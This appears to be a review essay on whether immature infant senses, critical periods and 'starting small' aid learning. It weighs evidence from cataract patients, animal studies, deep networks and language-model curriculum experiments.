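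Each unit in the network's first layer responds to a small patch of the image, called its receptive field. Training on blurred photographs made these fields larger. According to the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018), even a fairly short blurred stage was enough to enlarge them, and they stayed large when sharp photographs followed. The researchers then tested each network on faces with different amounts of blur. The network that went from blurred to sharp did best across the whole range, followed by the one that went from sharp to blurred, and then the one that saw only sharp faces.

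### Does the order matter, or just the variety?

Gal Katzhendler and Daphna Weinshall, computer scientists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, objected in a letter, *Potential upside of high initial visual acuity?* (2019), that a network trained on blurred faces should be better at recognising them, regardless of when in training it saw them. They reproduced the original result, but pointed out that the network trained only on sharp faces was better at recognising sharp ones. The blurred-first network scored higher overall only because the tests also included blurred faces. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (Katzhendler and Weinshall, 2019) gives the experiments in more detail.

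They then added the missing comparison, a network trained on a mix of blurred and sharp faces from the start. It did better than the network trained on blurred faces first at every level of blur.

Their next experiment was closer to a child's experience. The original researchers had used blurred test images to represent distant faces, which people see throughout life, so a realistic second stage of training should include blurred faces too. Katzhendler and Weinshall gave one network 250 passes through blurred faces and then 500 through a mixture of blurred and sharp ones. They gave another network only the 500 mixed passes. The network that started with blurred faces did worse, despite the extra training. When they imitated distance more realistically, by shrinking the faces instead of blurring them, the blurred start again gave no advantage.

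They also tested whether larger receptive fields are useful for anything else. They used each network's learned features to classify new faces, indoor scenes and flowers. The features from the sharp-only network worked better, although neither network's features helped much with flowers.

In a published reply, Vogelsang and colleagues maintained that degraded early vision may be adaptive. Their hypothesis doesn't require blurred-first training to be the best possible method, since a newborn can't choose a mixture that includes sharp images. Lu and colleagues add that poor vision does a baby little harm while its parents look after it, whereas an adult whose sight kept blurring at random would be in danger. These are reasonable points about why a blurred stage might come early, but they don't explain why the blurred stage made things worse in the experiment.

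Other networks have given mixed results. Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023), in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, found that gradually reducing blur helped a network learn everyday categories, but only when the pictures were in greyscale. Networks trained on blurred and then clear faces stay good at recognising blurred faces, but networks trained the same way on objects lose much of their ability to recognise blurred objects. Unlike a brain, an ordinary network can change as easily at the end of training as at the beginning, so *Computationally Probing the Role of Time‐Limited Neuronal Plasticity in Early Visual Development* varies how fast the network learns over time. It still finds benefits from starting with blurred images, but describes them as incomplete.

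### Faces and objects after surgery

Children with cataracts provide a way to test the hypothesis without networks. Before surgery, some of them can see crude patterns about as well as a newborn can. Because these children have had a blurry stage, the hypothesis predicts that they will learn to recognise faces after treatment, and that children who could see less than a newborn will not. It predicts that both groups will learn to recognise objects, which people can often do from local details.

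In *Face-specific identification impairments following sight-providing treatment* (2024), Gilad-Gutnick, Hu and colleagues tested this with 36 Project Prakash patients who had surgery between the ages of 5 and 23. They split the patients into two groups, with acuity before surgery above or below 20/850. In one task, patients memorised eight faces and then picked the familiar face from each of 24 pairs. In another, they studied a face from three angles and then had to pick it out of three faces. Equivalent tasks used flowers and bicycles. The researchers also tested 29 children with normal sight wearing goggles that blurred their vision.

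Before surgery, patients whose vision was worse than a newborn's scored near chance on every test. At least three years after surgery, they recognised flowers and bicycles about as well as sighted children wearing goggles that blurred their vision to 20/200, but they had not reliably improved at recognising faces. Patients who had newborn-like vision before surgery improved at both. The two groups had similar acuity after surgery, so how clearly they saw during the tests can't explain the difference.

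This is the pattern the hypothesis predicts, but the statistics are weak. A direct test of whether the two groups differed in how they improved on faces and objects found no significant effect. The researchers relied instead on separate before-and-after comparisons and didn't correct for the number they made. A significant improvement in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. Many patients also missed some sessions.

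The bigger problem is that the patients who had a blurry stage were also less deprived. They had seen crude patterns for years, while the others had seen almost none. Any theory in which the brain needs early visual experience would predict that they do better. Maurer and Lewis (2013), in *Sensitive Periods in Visual Development*, hold that early patterned input helps build or preserve the circuits that later vision depends on. On this view, the harm comes from having no patterns at the right time, and the sharpness of the first ones doesn't matter. Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues accept that they can't rule out this explanation.

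Babies who have cataract surgery in their first year help distinguish between the explanations. In 1999 Daphne Maurer, Terri Lewis and their colleagues tested 28 babies aged one week to nine months immediately after treatment and found that their acuity was no better than a newborn's, so these babies did start with blurred vision. Yet in 2001 Richard Le Grand and colleagues, including Maurer, reported that people treated at two to six months of age still had trouble with the spacing of facial features at least nine years later.

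High initial acuity can't explain the trouble in patients whose vision started out blurry. Their blurry stage was short, since acuity improves quickly after treatment and reaches the normal range by about the first birthday. A defender could argue that it was too short to help, but a short blurry stage was enough in the 2018 network. Early deprivation looks like the better explanation for these patients, and it could be the whole explanation for the Project Prakash children too.

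A trial could test the remaining possibility by giving some children, after surgery, glasses that blur their sight at first and gradually let it clear. If sharp early vision is part of the problem, these children should become better at recognising faces than children who get ordinary glasses. If deprivation did all the damage, the blur should make no difference or do harm.

### Colour and fine alignment

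The same research group has extended its argument to colour. In *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (Science, 2024), Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues tested 10 children months or years after surgery. The children recognised fewer objects in greyscale pictures than in colour ones, while sighted children of the same age did equally well with both. The researchers suggest that newborns learn to recognise things by light and dark because they can't yet see much colour, and that late-sighted children come to depend on colour because they have it from the start. A version of AlexNet trained on greyscale pictures before colour ones did well on both, while one trained in the opposite order did worse on greyscale.

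The result in children may come from how the researchers compared the scores. Sighted children got nearly everything right in greyscale, so colour could hardly improve their scores. Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, reanalysed the data using log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the proportion of correct answers. On this scale, improving from 95% to 98% is about as big a step as from 60% to 80%. The difference between the groups disappeared. In the draft they submitted, the data favoured a model with no group difference by a factor of between 3 and 33, depending on the assumptions.

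Wallis and Martin also noticed that every child saw the greyscale pictures before the colour ones, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. With only 10 patients and these two problems, the study provides little evidence that early colour vision does any harm.

Late-sighted children can recover some abilities that require the cortex to combine many signals. One is vernier acuity, the ability to notice that two line segments are slightly out of line, even when the offset is narrower than a single cone. It starts out worse than ordinary acuity in babies but can be ten times better by adulthood. Vogelsang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *The Status of Vernier Acuity Following Late Sight Onset*, followed Project Prakash children after surgery and found that their vernier acuity also overtook their ordinary acuity, though by less than in sighted children. So starting to see late,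 with sharp vision, doesn't prevent the cortex from learning to combine signals over short distances. Recognising the layout of a face requires combining signals over much longer distances, and that ability may be harder to recover.

### Training networks on an infant's view

Most of these network experiments changed only blur or colour, usually in one or two steps. Lu and colleagues made acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision all mature gradually. They trained their networks to name objects in up to 1.5 million photographs, altered to approximate what a person of a given age could see. In the version they used for most tests, each pass through the photographs represented two months of life.

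They were mainly interested in shape bias. A picture can combine the outline of an aeroplane with the skin of an elephant, and a viewer who has to name it must choose between them. Over many such pictures,

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape counts the answers that match the outline and N_texture the answers that match the surface. Answers that match neither don't count. Adults score about 0.96 and four-year-olds about 0.90, while standard networks usually score between 0.2 and 0.4.

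Lu and colleagues then let only some parts of vision mature, and gave the network adult-quality input for the rest:

| What matured during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| Nothing (sharp, full-colour photographs throughout) | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Contrast made far more difference than blur, which had received most of the attention. The small effect of blur fits earlier results. *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* reports a modest gain in shape bias when images go from blurred to clear.

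The comparison between contrast and blur isn't entirely fair, however. To imitate low contrast sensitivity, the researchers broke each photograph down into stripes of different widths and deleted the components weaker than a threshold:

T = P_max × β(1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P_max is the strength of the photograph's strongest component, t is the simulated age in months, and C is the contrast sensitivity measured in people of that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. No human data determine β and λ, so the researchers tried four values of one and three of the other, and chose settings based on the network's accuracy and shape bias. They set the amount of blur directly from measured acuity. The contrast filter also removes much of the fine detail, because the narrow stripes in most photographs are weak. Each row of the table comes from a single trained network, so small differences, such as 0.41 versus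 0.44, mean little.

The evidence for the overall effect is stronger. Using the same settings, the researchers found a higher shape bias with three collections of photographs and eight other network designs. Any loss of accuracy was small. One version reached a shape bias of 0.83 and lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy, while a milder version reached 0.70 and gained two points.

The networks also did better on tests that the researchers hadn't used to choose the settings. One test uses scenes with simple shapes hidden in them, such as a village whose buildings form a cat. A standard network found 9% of the shapes, and the most shape-biased version found 36%. Training on photographs with altered textures is a well-known way to increase shape bias, but a network trained that way found only 14%, so a high shape bias doesn't guarantee that a network can use shape in other tasks.

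Lu and colleagues also addressed the objection about variety by training a network on the same range of blur, contrast and colour, but with the simulated ages shuffled. This network had a clearly lower shape bias than the one trained in the right order. Order therefore seems to matter for what a network relies on, even if Katzhendler and Weinshall are right that it doesn't improve accuracy on faces.

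The network became strongly shape-biased at a simulated age of about 20 months, which Lu and colleagues compare to the shape bias children show at around two. The match is weak evidence, because the researchers chose how many months each pass represented. Showing the conflicting pictures to late-sighted children would be more informative. If gradual maturation makes people rely on shape, those children should choose the texture much more often than sighted children who see the pictures through blurring goggles. Deprivation would still be a confound, but a normal shape bias in the late-sighted children would count heavily against the theory.

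### Adaptation or by-product?

Even if poor early vision does help, evolution may not have favoured it for that reason. Babies might see badly simply because their retinas are still developing. In *From Degraded Inputs to Robust Sensory Cognition*, Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues propose that the early limits may act as useful biases instead of being "mere biological constraints", but a limit can be a biological constraint and still be useful. For example, a fetus hears muffled sounds because its mother's body and the fluid around it block high frequencies. Sinha's group has used network models to argue that this prepares the child to recognise emotions in voices. If that is true, the benefit comes from the physics of the womb, which would muffle sounds even if doing so had no benefit.

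To show that blurry vision is an adaptation, researchers would need evidence that it lasts longer than the eye needs to develop, or that selection has adjusted its length to suit what a species has to learn. The available comparison, between macaques and humans, suggests instead that the blurry stage is part of general growth and has no separate timetable. Davida Teller and her colleagues found that the acuity of infant macaques follows much the same course as that of human babies, but about four times as fast, so a week in a monkey's life corresponds to a month in a baby's. Macaques also mature faster in many other ways.

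Early blur could have begun as a by-product and still become something that development depends on. Nearly every infant primate has started life with blurred, low-contrast sight for millions of years, so evolution could have shaped the cortex to rely on it, just as it shaped indigo buntings to rely on the stars. The genome wouldn't have to encode a preference for shape, because a slowly maturing eye would lead almost every sighted child to learn one.

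## What do critical periods do, and are they evolved instructions?

Experience affects the visual cortex more at some ages than at others. Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel showed this in the early 1960s by stitching one of a kitten's eyes shut for its first three months. The closed lid let in light but no shapes. When they opened the eye, it was healthy, but the kitten was blind in it. According to *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, only 1 of 84 cells in the visual cortex responded to that eye, whereas most cells normally respond to both. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect.

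A cell's preference for one eye is called its ocular dominance. Closing one of a kitten's eyes can shift this preference during a critical period. Hubel and Wiesel (1970) found in *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure* that this period begins suddenly near the start of the fourth week of life. It lasts three to four months in cats, according to Wiesel's (1981) Nobel lecture, *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*. Macaques are most sensitive to eye closure for their first six weeks and lose this plasticity by the age of two. In humans, some sensitivity may last for five to ten years.

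Lack of use can't be the whole explanation, because closing both eyes does less damage than closing one. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that more than half of the cells in kittens with both eyes closed still responded to both eyes. The eyes seem to compete for cells, and an open eye takes over from a closed one. Wiesel and Hubel could reverse the takeover in monkeys by opening the first eye and closing the other, if they did it early. At three or six weeks of age, nearly all the cells switched to the newly opened eye. At one year, this no longer happened, even though the second eye stayed shut for two and a half years.

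Wiesel and Hubel also concluded that innate mechanisms give cells their preferences for lines at particular angles and their connections to both eyes. So the critical period adjusts a cortex that already has some structure. According to *GABA through the Ages*, this is when each cell normally comes to prefer the same angle through both eyes.

### What opens and closes the window?

Most of the evidence about the mechanism comes from mice. Their critical period peaks about 28 days after birth and ends gradually. By day 32, closing an eye for a few days no longer has a detectable effect, but longer closures still have one until about day 100.

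The period opens when inhibitory neurons mature, especially parvalbumin cells, which are named after a protein they contain. Inhibitory neurons quieten their neighbours by releasing a chemical called GABA. *From Resilience to Vulnerability* describes experiments on mice without the gene GAD65, which neurons need to produce enough GABA. Closing an eye for four days at the usual age shifted these mice's ocular dominance only if the researchers also infused the visual cortex with a benzodiazepine, a drug that strengthens the effect of GABA. In normal mice, benzodiazepines opened the period early, at 15 to 20 days. The young cortex can therefore change before the period normally starts, and inhibition determines when the period opens.

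As the period ends, a mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net forms around the parvalbumin cells. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues injected the visual cortex of adult rats with chondroitinase, an enzyme that breaks down these nets. Closing one eye then shifted the rats' ocular dominance, although *Mouse vision as a gateway for understanding how experience shapes neural circuits* calls the restored plasticity modest. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* lists several other molecular brakes, including a receptor that responds to the insulation around nerve fibres, and says that lifting them can also restore plasticity in adults.

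The nets restrict plasticity through cell signalling as well as by forming a physical barrier. Lesnikova, Casarotto and colleagues (2021), in *Chondroitinase and Antidepressants Promote Plasticity by Releasing TRKB from Dephosphorylating Control*, found that the enzyme restores plasticity only if parvalbumin cells have a working receptor for a growth signal. The sugar in the nets also helps to start the critical period. In *Chondroitin Sulfate Is Required for Onset and Offset of Critical Period Plasticity*, mice that made too little of this sugar had no normal critical period, but a benzodiazepine could induce plasticity even in adulthood, after day 60. Their cortex apparently still needed a signal to become plastic and could respond to it at any age.

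### Is there a cut-off age for grammar?

People who start a second language as adults usually end up with worse grammar than people who started as children. Researchers have disagreed widely about when the ability to learn a language declines. *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* lists proposed cut-offs from 9 to 18 years of age, and as early as 12 months for the sounds of a language.

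How well people eventually speak a language is a poor guide to how fast they could learn it at each age. Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker (2018) explain why in *A critical period for second language acquisition*. Suppose learning ability collapses at 15 and mastering a grammar takes ten years. Anyone who starts after age five will not have enough time to master it. Final skill will therefore decline with starting age from five onward, even though the ability to learn stays intact until 15.

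To separate the two, they needed an enormous sample, which they got from an online grammar quiz that guessed people's native language. They fitted a model to answers from 669,498 people, accounting for each person's current age, age at first exposure and years of experience. They estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays constant until age 17.4 and then declines steadily. Scientific American's *At What Age Does Our Ability to Learn a New Language* points out that people still needed to start by about age 10 to reach a native level.

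van der Slik, Schepens and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Critical Period Claim Revisited* and concluded that the single cut-off was an artefact. When they modelled each type of learner separately, a continuous decline fitted better for monolinguals, bilinguals and people who had moved to an English-speaking country early. The exceptions were people who learned without immersion or began it late. Many people without immersion learn English at school, so a sharp drop at about 17 might partly reflect the end of their lessons. Hartshorne has since added data from another 466,607 people and again found a sharp decline.

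The University of Groningen's *No critical period for learning grammar* (2016) reports that brain responses to grammatical errors were gradually less native-like in people who had started learning the language later. It presents this as evidence against a critical period, but Hartshorne and colleagues argue that a sudden loss of learning ability could also produce a gradual decline in final skill. The data clearly show that later starters do worse, but they don't establish that an inherited switch turns off the ability to learn. Interference from the first language could contribute, and so could young children's limited memory, which Elissa Newport suggests helps them learn.

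### Networks with a damaging childhood

Artificial networks have no parvalbumin cells, so any critical period they show must have another cause. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories. They first trained it on photographs blurred by shrinking them to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging them again, then gave it 160 passes through sharp ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never recovered, and its final error was up to three times the normal level.

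Blurring the photographs for 40 passes did the most damage early in training, when the network was improving fastest, and almost none later. Turning the photographs upside down for a while did no lasting harm. Replacing them with random noise did less harm than blurring them, probably because the network learned from blurred photographs that images contain no fine detail, but learned nothing about images from noise.

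This doesn't contradict the studies in which early blur helped networks recognise faces, because Achille and colleagues tested their network only on sharp photographs.

The network had a critical period even without the timetable that the researchers had built into its training. In the original experiment, they reduced the size of the network's adjustments by 3% after each pass, so by pass 60 it was learning at only 16% of its original rate. When they repeated the experiment with a constant rate, the critical period lasted longer but didn't disappear.

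To find out what changed inside the network, they measured the Fisher information in its weights, which is high when small changes to the weights would greatly alter the network's answers. They calculated the total as

tr(F) = E‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²

Here x is an image, y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions, and p(y|x) is the probability the network gives that label. ∇ stands for how much log p would change if each weight changed slightly, and E is an average over images and labels. This total rose steeply at first, then fell as accuracy levelled off. The network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. Achille and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of "Information Plasticity", the network's ability to redistribute what it has learned among its layers.

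The match is striking, but a fall in Fisher information doesn't by itself show that a network has become harder to change. For a network with one weight and two possible answers, the Fisher information is x²p(1 − p), where x is the input and p is the probability the network gives to one of the answers. With x = 1, this is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so it falls just because the network has become more confident. If the images change and its confident answers are now wrong, the errors can still produce large corrections to the weight.

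### Two eyes in a very simple network

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks whose layers only multiply and add, which makes their learning possible to analyse mathematically. They gave a network two pathways, A and B, to represent two eyes. If the network has to learn a feature of strength S, the pathways' contributions must eventually add up to S. In the simplest case, B's contribution grows at a rate proportional to

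k_B^(2 − 2/D) × (S − k_A − k_B)

where k_A and k_B are the current contributions and D is the number of layers. The expression in brackets is the remaining error. If B can't learn for a while, A reduces the error to zero by itself, and B then has nothing left to learn. Depth makes a head start more valuable. With one layer, the pathways grow equally fast. With two, a pathway that is ten times ahead grows ten times as fast, and with three, about 21 times as fast.

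The model also reproduces the result of an experiment by Ray Guillery, who closed one eye of young animals and damaged a small part of the other eye's retina. The closed eye kept its influence over the part of the cortex where it had no competition. In the network, the blocked pathway learned only the feature that the researchers removed from the other pathway.

This explains why one eye takes over, but not why the takeover becomes permanent. On this account, pathway B can still learn and only lacks an error to learn from, so silencing A at any age should let B recover. However, closing the dominant eye in Wiesel and Hubel's one-year-old monkeys didn't let the other eye recover, so the cortex must have lost some plasticity as well.

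Kleinman and colleagues also trained networks to fill in the missing numbers in a table. Training first on a more complicated table could permanently harm a network's performance on a simpler one, but not if the network had only one layer or saw enough of the numbers. These critical periods depend on multiple layers and scarce data, so learning doesn't always produce them.

Networks can also lose plasticity through long training. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks in succession, and accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes this loss from Kleinman's result, in which one half of a network compensates for a defect in the other.

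### A second language for a language model

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained language models on English and either German or Finnish. Some models saw both languages from the start, and others began English only after finishing the first language. If learning itself ends the critical period, the models that began English late should have done worse. They did as well or slightly better, even after 48 passes through the first-language data.

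They also forgot the first language almost completely once they stopped seeing it. Human adults who emigrate rarely do this, although children can. Christophe Pallier and colleagues (2003) studied adults who had been adopted from Korea into French families, some as late as age eight, and found that they no longer recognised Korean.

The researchers then added a brake. Before English began, they changed the quantity that training reduces to, in essence,

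English error + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is a weight's value after the first language, θᵢ is its current value, and Fᵢ is its Fisher information. The penalty discourages changes to the weights on which the first language depends most. The models now kept much of their first language and learned English worse, as human adults do. A very large λ preserved the first language fully but almost prevented them from learning English.

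Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that critical periods aren't an inevitable result of successful learning, but that their experiment is only weak evidence for an innate cause in humans. That seems right, because each model was trained on 600 million words or word pieces per language, far more than a child hears, and scarcer data might give a different result. A first language is also useful preparation for a second, unlike blurred photographs, which are poor preparation for sharp ones.

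### Does learning set the timing, or does evolution?

Learning alone can make early experience unusually important, at least in deep networks with limited or misleading early data. Some of the brain's critical period effects may therefore arise without evolved instructions for them. Achille and colleagues suggest that brains might lose physical connections because they have already lost Information Plasticity.

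The molecular brakes are evidence that past learning can't be the whole explanation, since dissolving the nets around some cells in the adult cortex makes it changeable again. Derek Southwell and colleagues (2010) found even better evidence by transplanting inhibitory neurons from mouse embryos into young mice. A new period of plasticity opened after the normal one had ended, when the transplanted cells reached the age at which such cells normally open it, so the neurons themselves seem to set the timing.

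Experience can alter that timetable. Raising animals in the dark lengthens the critical period, and *Early life adversity shapes neural circuit function during sensitive postnatal developmental periods* links early hardship to fewer parvalbumin cells and more perineuronal nets later. The inherited instruction may therefore tie the end of the period more to how much the animal has seen than to a set day, such as day 32. In imprinting, too, successful learning helps end the critical period.

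It is less certain that evolution adjusted the timing to suit what each species has to learn. The critical period lasts up to two years in macaques and five to ten in humans, but this may only reflect the species' general pace of growth, which differs by roughly the same factor. Selection could have adjusted the timing, though, because changing a single gene can move the end of the period. According to *An opposing function of paralogs in balancing developmental synapse maturation*, mice without a protein called PSD-93 lose their plasticity early. This machinery fits the reward account's idea of an inherited schedule, since it controls when the cortex can change but contains no information about what the animal will see.

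### The price of stability

The end of a critical period protects what the brain has learned. Wiesel describes a monkey that had one eye shut for nine days, starting at three weeks old. After four years with both eyes open, that eye's acuity was 20/80 to 20/100, compared with 20/40 in the other. Closing an adult monkey's eye for a year and a half had no obvious effect on the cortex. If adults' brains stayed as plastic as infants', a swollen eyelid could permanently damage their sight.

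Continued practice can also prevent forgetting. Constantinescu's models kept their first language without any brake on learning if their training still included it alongside English. But an animal can't practise seeing through an injured eye, so it needs protection that doesn't depend on practice.

The drawback of critical periods is that early damage becomes hard to repair once they end. Movshon (1976) notes that later visual experience doesn't significantly reverse the effects of a closed eye on the cortex. About one adult in fifty has amblyopia, or poor vision from an eye problem in childhood, and babies born with cataracts need surgery very early. Adults do keep a little flexibility. *Brief localised monocular deprivation in adults alters binocular rivalry predominance retinotopically* reports that patching an adult's eye for two and a half hours temporarily makes that eye more dominant,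 the opposite of what happens in a kitten.

It makes most sense for a critical period to close early when early experience reliably predicts later experience. A baby's two eyes will look at the same scenes for life, but a child may later live among people who speak another language. If selection adjusted each critical period separately, grammar should stay learnable for longer than ocular dominance stays changeable. Most estimates fit this prediction, but the same pattern would appear if brain areas for complex abilities simply matured later than the areas that supply them with information.

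## Does it help to start small?

If early experience has lasting effects, the order of a child's experiences may matter too. In machine learning, a curriculum is an ordering of training material, usually from simple to complex. A child could get a curriculum without a teacher if its own immaturity hid the difficult material until later. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, suggested that this might explain why evolution hasn't shortened childhood, which is dangerous for children and demanding for their parents. His evidence was an artificial network that learned a small language only if it started with a handicap.

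### A network that needed a handicap

Elman's language had about two dozen English words. Verbs had to agree with their subjects, some verbs required an object while others could not take one, and clauses could contain other clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network received one word at a time and predicted the next. After each word, the activity of its 70 internal units fed back in with the next word, and this was its only memory of the sentence so far. To predict the verb after "boys who the girl chases", the network had to retain the fact that "boys" is plural.

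When Elman trained the network on the whole language at once, it failed even on the sentences in its training set. It sometimes matched the main verb to a distant subject but got an easier pair wrong, as in "the boys who the girl chase see the dog". He then tried two gentler starts, each with five phases:

| Phase | Staged input: share of sentences with a clause inside | Growing memory: words before the feedback was wiped |
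|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3–4 |
| 2 | 25% | 4–5 |
| 3 | 50% | 5–6 |
| 4 | 75% | 6–7 |
| 5 | 100% | Never wiped |

Both versions worked, even on sentences the networks hadn't trained on. The second network received the full language throughout and needed 12 passes in the first phase instead of five, but then learned quickly. Elman considered this version the better model of childhood, because children hear complicated sentences from the start while their memory and attention are still growing.

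His explanation is that a short memory filters the input. Long sentences become noise, and the network learns from the short stretches that fit in its memory. These are enough for it to learn to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural. The network changes its weights gradually and keeps no record of old examples, so it can't abandon a bad hypothesis and jump to a very different one. If it learns the basic distinctions first, its later search begins near a good solution.

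For the same reason, starting with simple examples can stop a network from learning the right rule. Suppose a network has to output 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. If the trainer at first leaves out the case where both inputs are 1, the network learns to output 1 whenever either input is 1, and it typically can't correct this when the trainer adds the missing case. A simple start therefore helps only if the easy examples lead the network towards the right rule.

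### Less is more

Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that children learn languages well partly because they take in less than adults do, an idea she called "less is more". She studied deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for decades. Those who had learned it from birth combined the parts of complex signs consistently, while those who had started after age 12 often used whole signs as if they had no parts. In her account, an adult remembers the whole sign and its meaning, then has to work out which part means what. A child remembers only fragments, which are often the units the language is built from.

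Some arithmetic shows why this could help. If a sign has three parts and its meaning has three parts, a learner who remembers everything could link any combination of one to any combination of the other:

(2³ − 1) × (2³ − 1) = 49

A learner who notices only one part of each has one possible link to consider. That link may be wrong, but across many uses of the sign there are only nine such links to compare.

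Experiments with adults support part of this idea. Jun Lai and Fenna Poletiek (2011) taught people an artificial language in which pairs of syllables were nested inside other pairs. They learned the pattern only if training began with enough simple pairs and added the nested ones in stages. So starting small can help people as well as networks, at least in a short laboratory session. But the experimenters chose the order, so the result doesn't show that a child's limited memory would have the same effect.

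### Did the network really need help?

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, ran 240 trials with a network of the same design as Elman's. In half of them, three-quarters of the sentences contained embedded clauses from the beginning. In the other half, training built up to that mixture in stages. Starting with the full mixture produced better results overall, and the staged start didn't do better with any of the six grammars they tried.

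Most of Rohde and Plaut's grammars also restricted which words made sense together. For example, only people could walk something else, and it had to be a dog. In some versions, these restrictions also linked an embedded clause to the noun it described, as they do in English. The more often the restrictions did this, the larger the advantage of starting with the full language. Rohde and Plaut argue that the words between a subject and its verb usually carry clues about the subject, so a network can learn short connections first and build up to long ones, even when it starts with the full language. Starting with only simple sentences, they argue, gives the network representations that it later has to reorganise.

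They had to construct a very unnatural language to find a clear benefit from starting small. Every sentence contained an embedded clause unconnected to the rest of the sentence, without even agreement between subject and verb. Starting small reduced the error on this language from 0.105 to 0.064. In *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) likewise concluded that limited memory wasn't necessary and became a hindrance as the language became more like English.

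Elman also used different settings from Rohde and Plaut. His network's initial weights were within 0.001 of zero, while theirs ranged from −1 to 1. With weights as small as Elman's, every word produces almost the same activity inside the network, which gives it little to learn from at first. When Rohde and Plaut switched to settings like his, their networks' error rose from 0.0042 to 0.088. Poor settings may therefore explain why Elman's network failed on the full language, but they don't explain why it succeeded with a staged start. Under these settings, Rohde and Plaut's staged networks did even worse, with an error of 0.107.

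Elman reported that he repeated his result with several network designs and ranges of initial weights, so the disagreement isn't fully resolved. Rohde and Plaut's evidence is stronger because they ran many more direct comparisons. However, their main averages include only the best 16 of every 20 networks, which would hide any difference in how often each method failed badly.

They also suggested that children might learn grammar without detailed innate knowledge of it. Marcus (1999), in a reply also titled *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, questioned whether such networks remove the need for specialised learning devices. He had argued a year earlier that a network with a separate input for each word can't extend a grammatical pattern to a word it has never trained on. Children do this easily, so the success of a network with 26 words is weak evidence about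 whether children need innate grammar, though it does undermine the claim that a generic learner has to start small.

### Curricula for language models

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues popularised curriculum learning among AI researchers in 2009. Their network was better at recognising rectangles, ellipses and triangles if it first trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. Mixing all the shapes together from the start worked less well, so the benefit didn't come only from the extra examples.

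Later results were less encouraging. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), Xiaoxia Wu, Ethan Dyer and Behnam Neyshabur tested thousands of orderings on standard collections of pictures. Under normal conditions, a random order did as well as going from easy to hard. The easy-first order helped when the researchers cut training short or many pictures had wrong labels.

Many entrants to the first BabyLM competition, which limits models to roughly the number of words a child encounters, tried a curriculum. Warstadt and colleagues report that most of these attempts failed and a few produced modest gains. By contrast, the winner among models trained on 10 million words used a different architecture and training method to score 80% on the main grammar test, compared with 63% for the organisers' best baseline.

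Entrants have ordered text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity. According to Bazin and colleagues, none of these orderings consistently improved the results, but orderings based on the model's own behaviour had substantial effects. In 2025, for instance, Loris Schoenegger and colleagues sorted text by how much each example influenced a model's predictions, and reported gains of more than 10 percentage points over a random order. In a related method, two of that year's winning entries trained models to fill in hidden words, and hid a word less often if the model could already predict it easily.

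Babies choose what to attend to, though no child could calculate the influence of every sentence it might hear. Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin (2012) found that seven- and eight-month-olds were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising. An inherited interest in moderately surprising things would let each baby adjust its curriculum as it learned, which fits the reward account well. This interest would also be simpler to inherit than a fixed list of lessons.

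Training language models on speech in the order children hear it as they grow up seems to matter little. Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank (2024) trained models on 29 million words of conversation with children and found that arranging the conversations by the children's ages made no meaningful difference, though the order of sentences within a conversation did matter.

Two recent studies suggest when a curriculum might help. Mohamed Elgaar and Hadi Amiri (2026) ordered text by features such as the age at which children learn its words. This improved the final accuracy of models with up to 160 million parameters, but the gains shrank in larger ones. Kairong Luo and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the adjustments made to a model usually get smaller as training goes on, so a curriculum that saves the best text until last partly wastes it. They made the adjustments shrink more slowly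 and averaged several late versions of the model, which improved average test scores by 1.64% over a random order. If the brain also becomes less plastic with age, its most useful lessons should come early.

Limited memory has helped language models more than Rohde and Plaut's results suggest. In 2025 Masato Mita, Ryo Yoshida and Yohei Oseki restricted how well small models could use distant words, then gradually relaxed the restriction. These models did better on grammar than models with full memory throughout or with a permanent limit. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning*, also from 2025, found that memory that always fades also helped, so memory may not need to grow.

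The difference may come from the type of network. Modern language models can access every earlier word equally easily, so a memory limit gives them a useful bias toward nearby words. Elman's type of network already had that bias because its memory faded. Human memory for exact words also fades quickly at any age, so it isn't obvious that a child benefits from remembering even less than an adult.

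### The curriculum a baby's body creates

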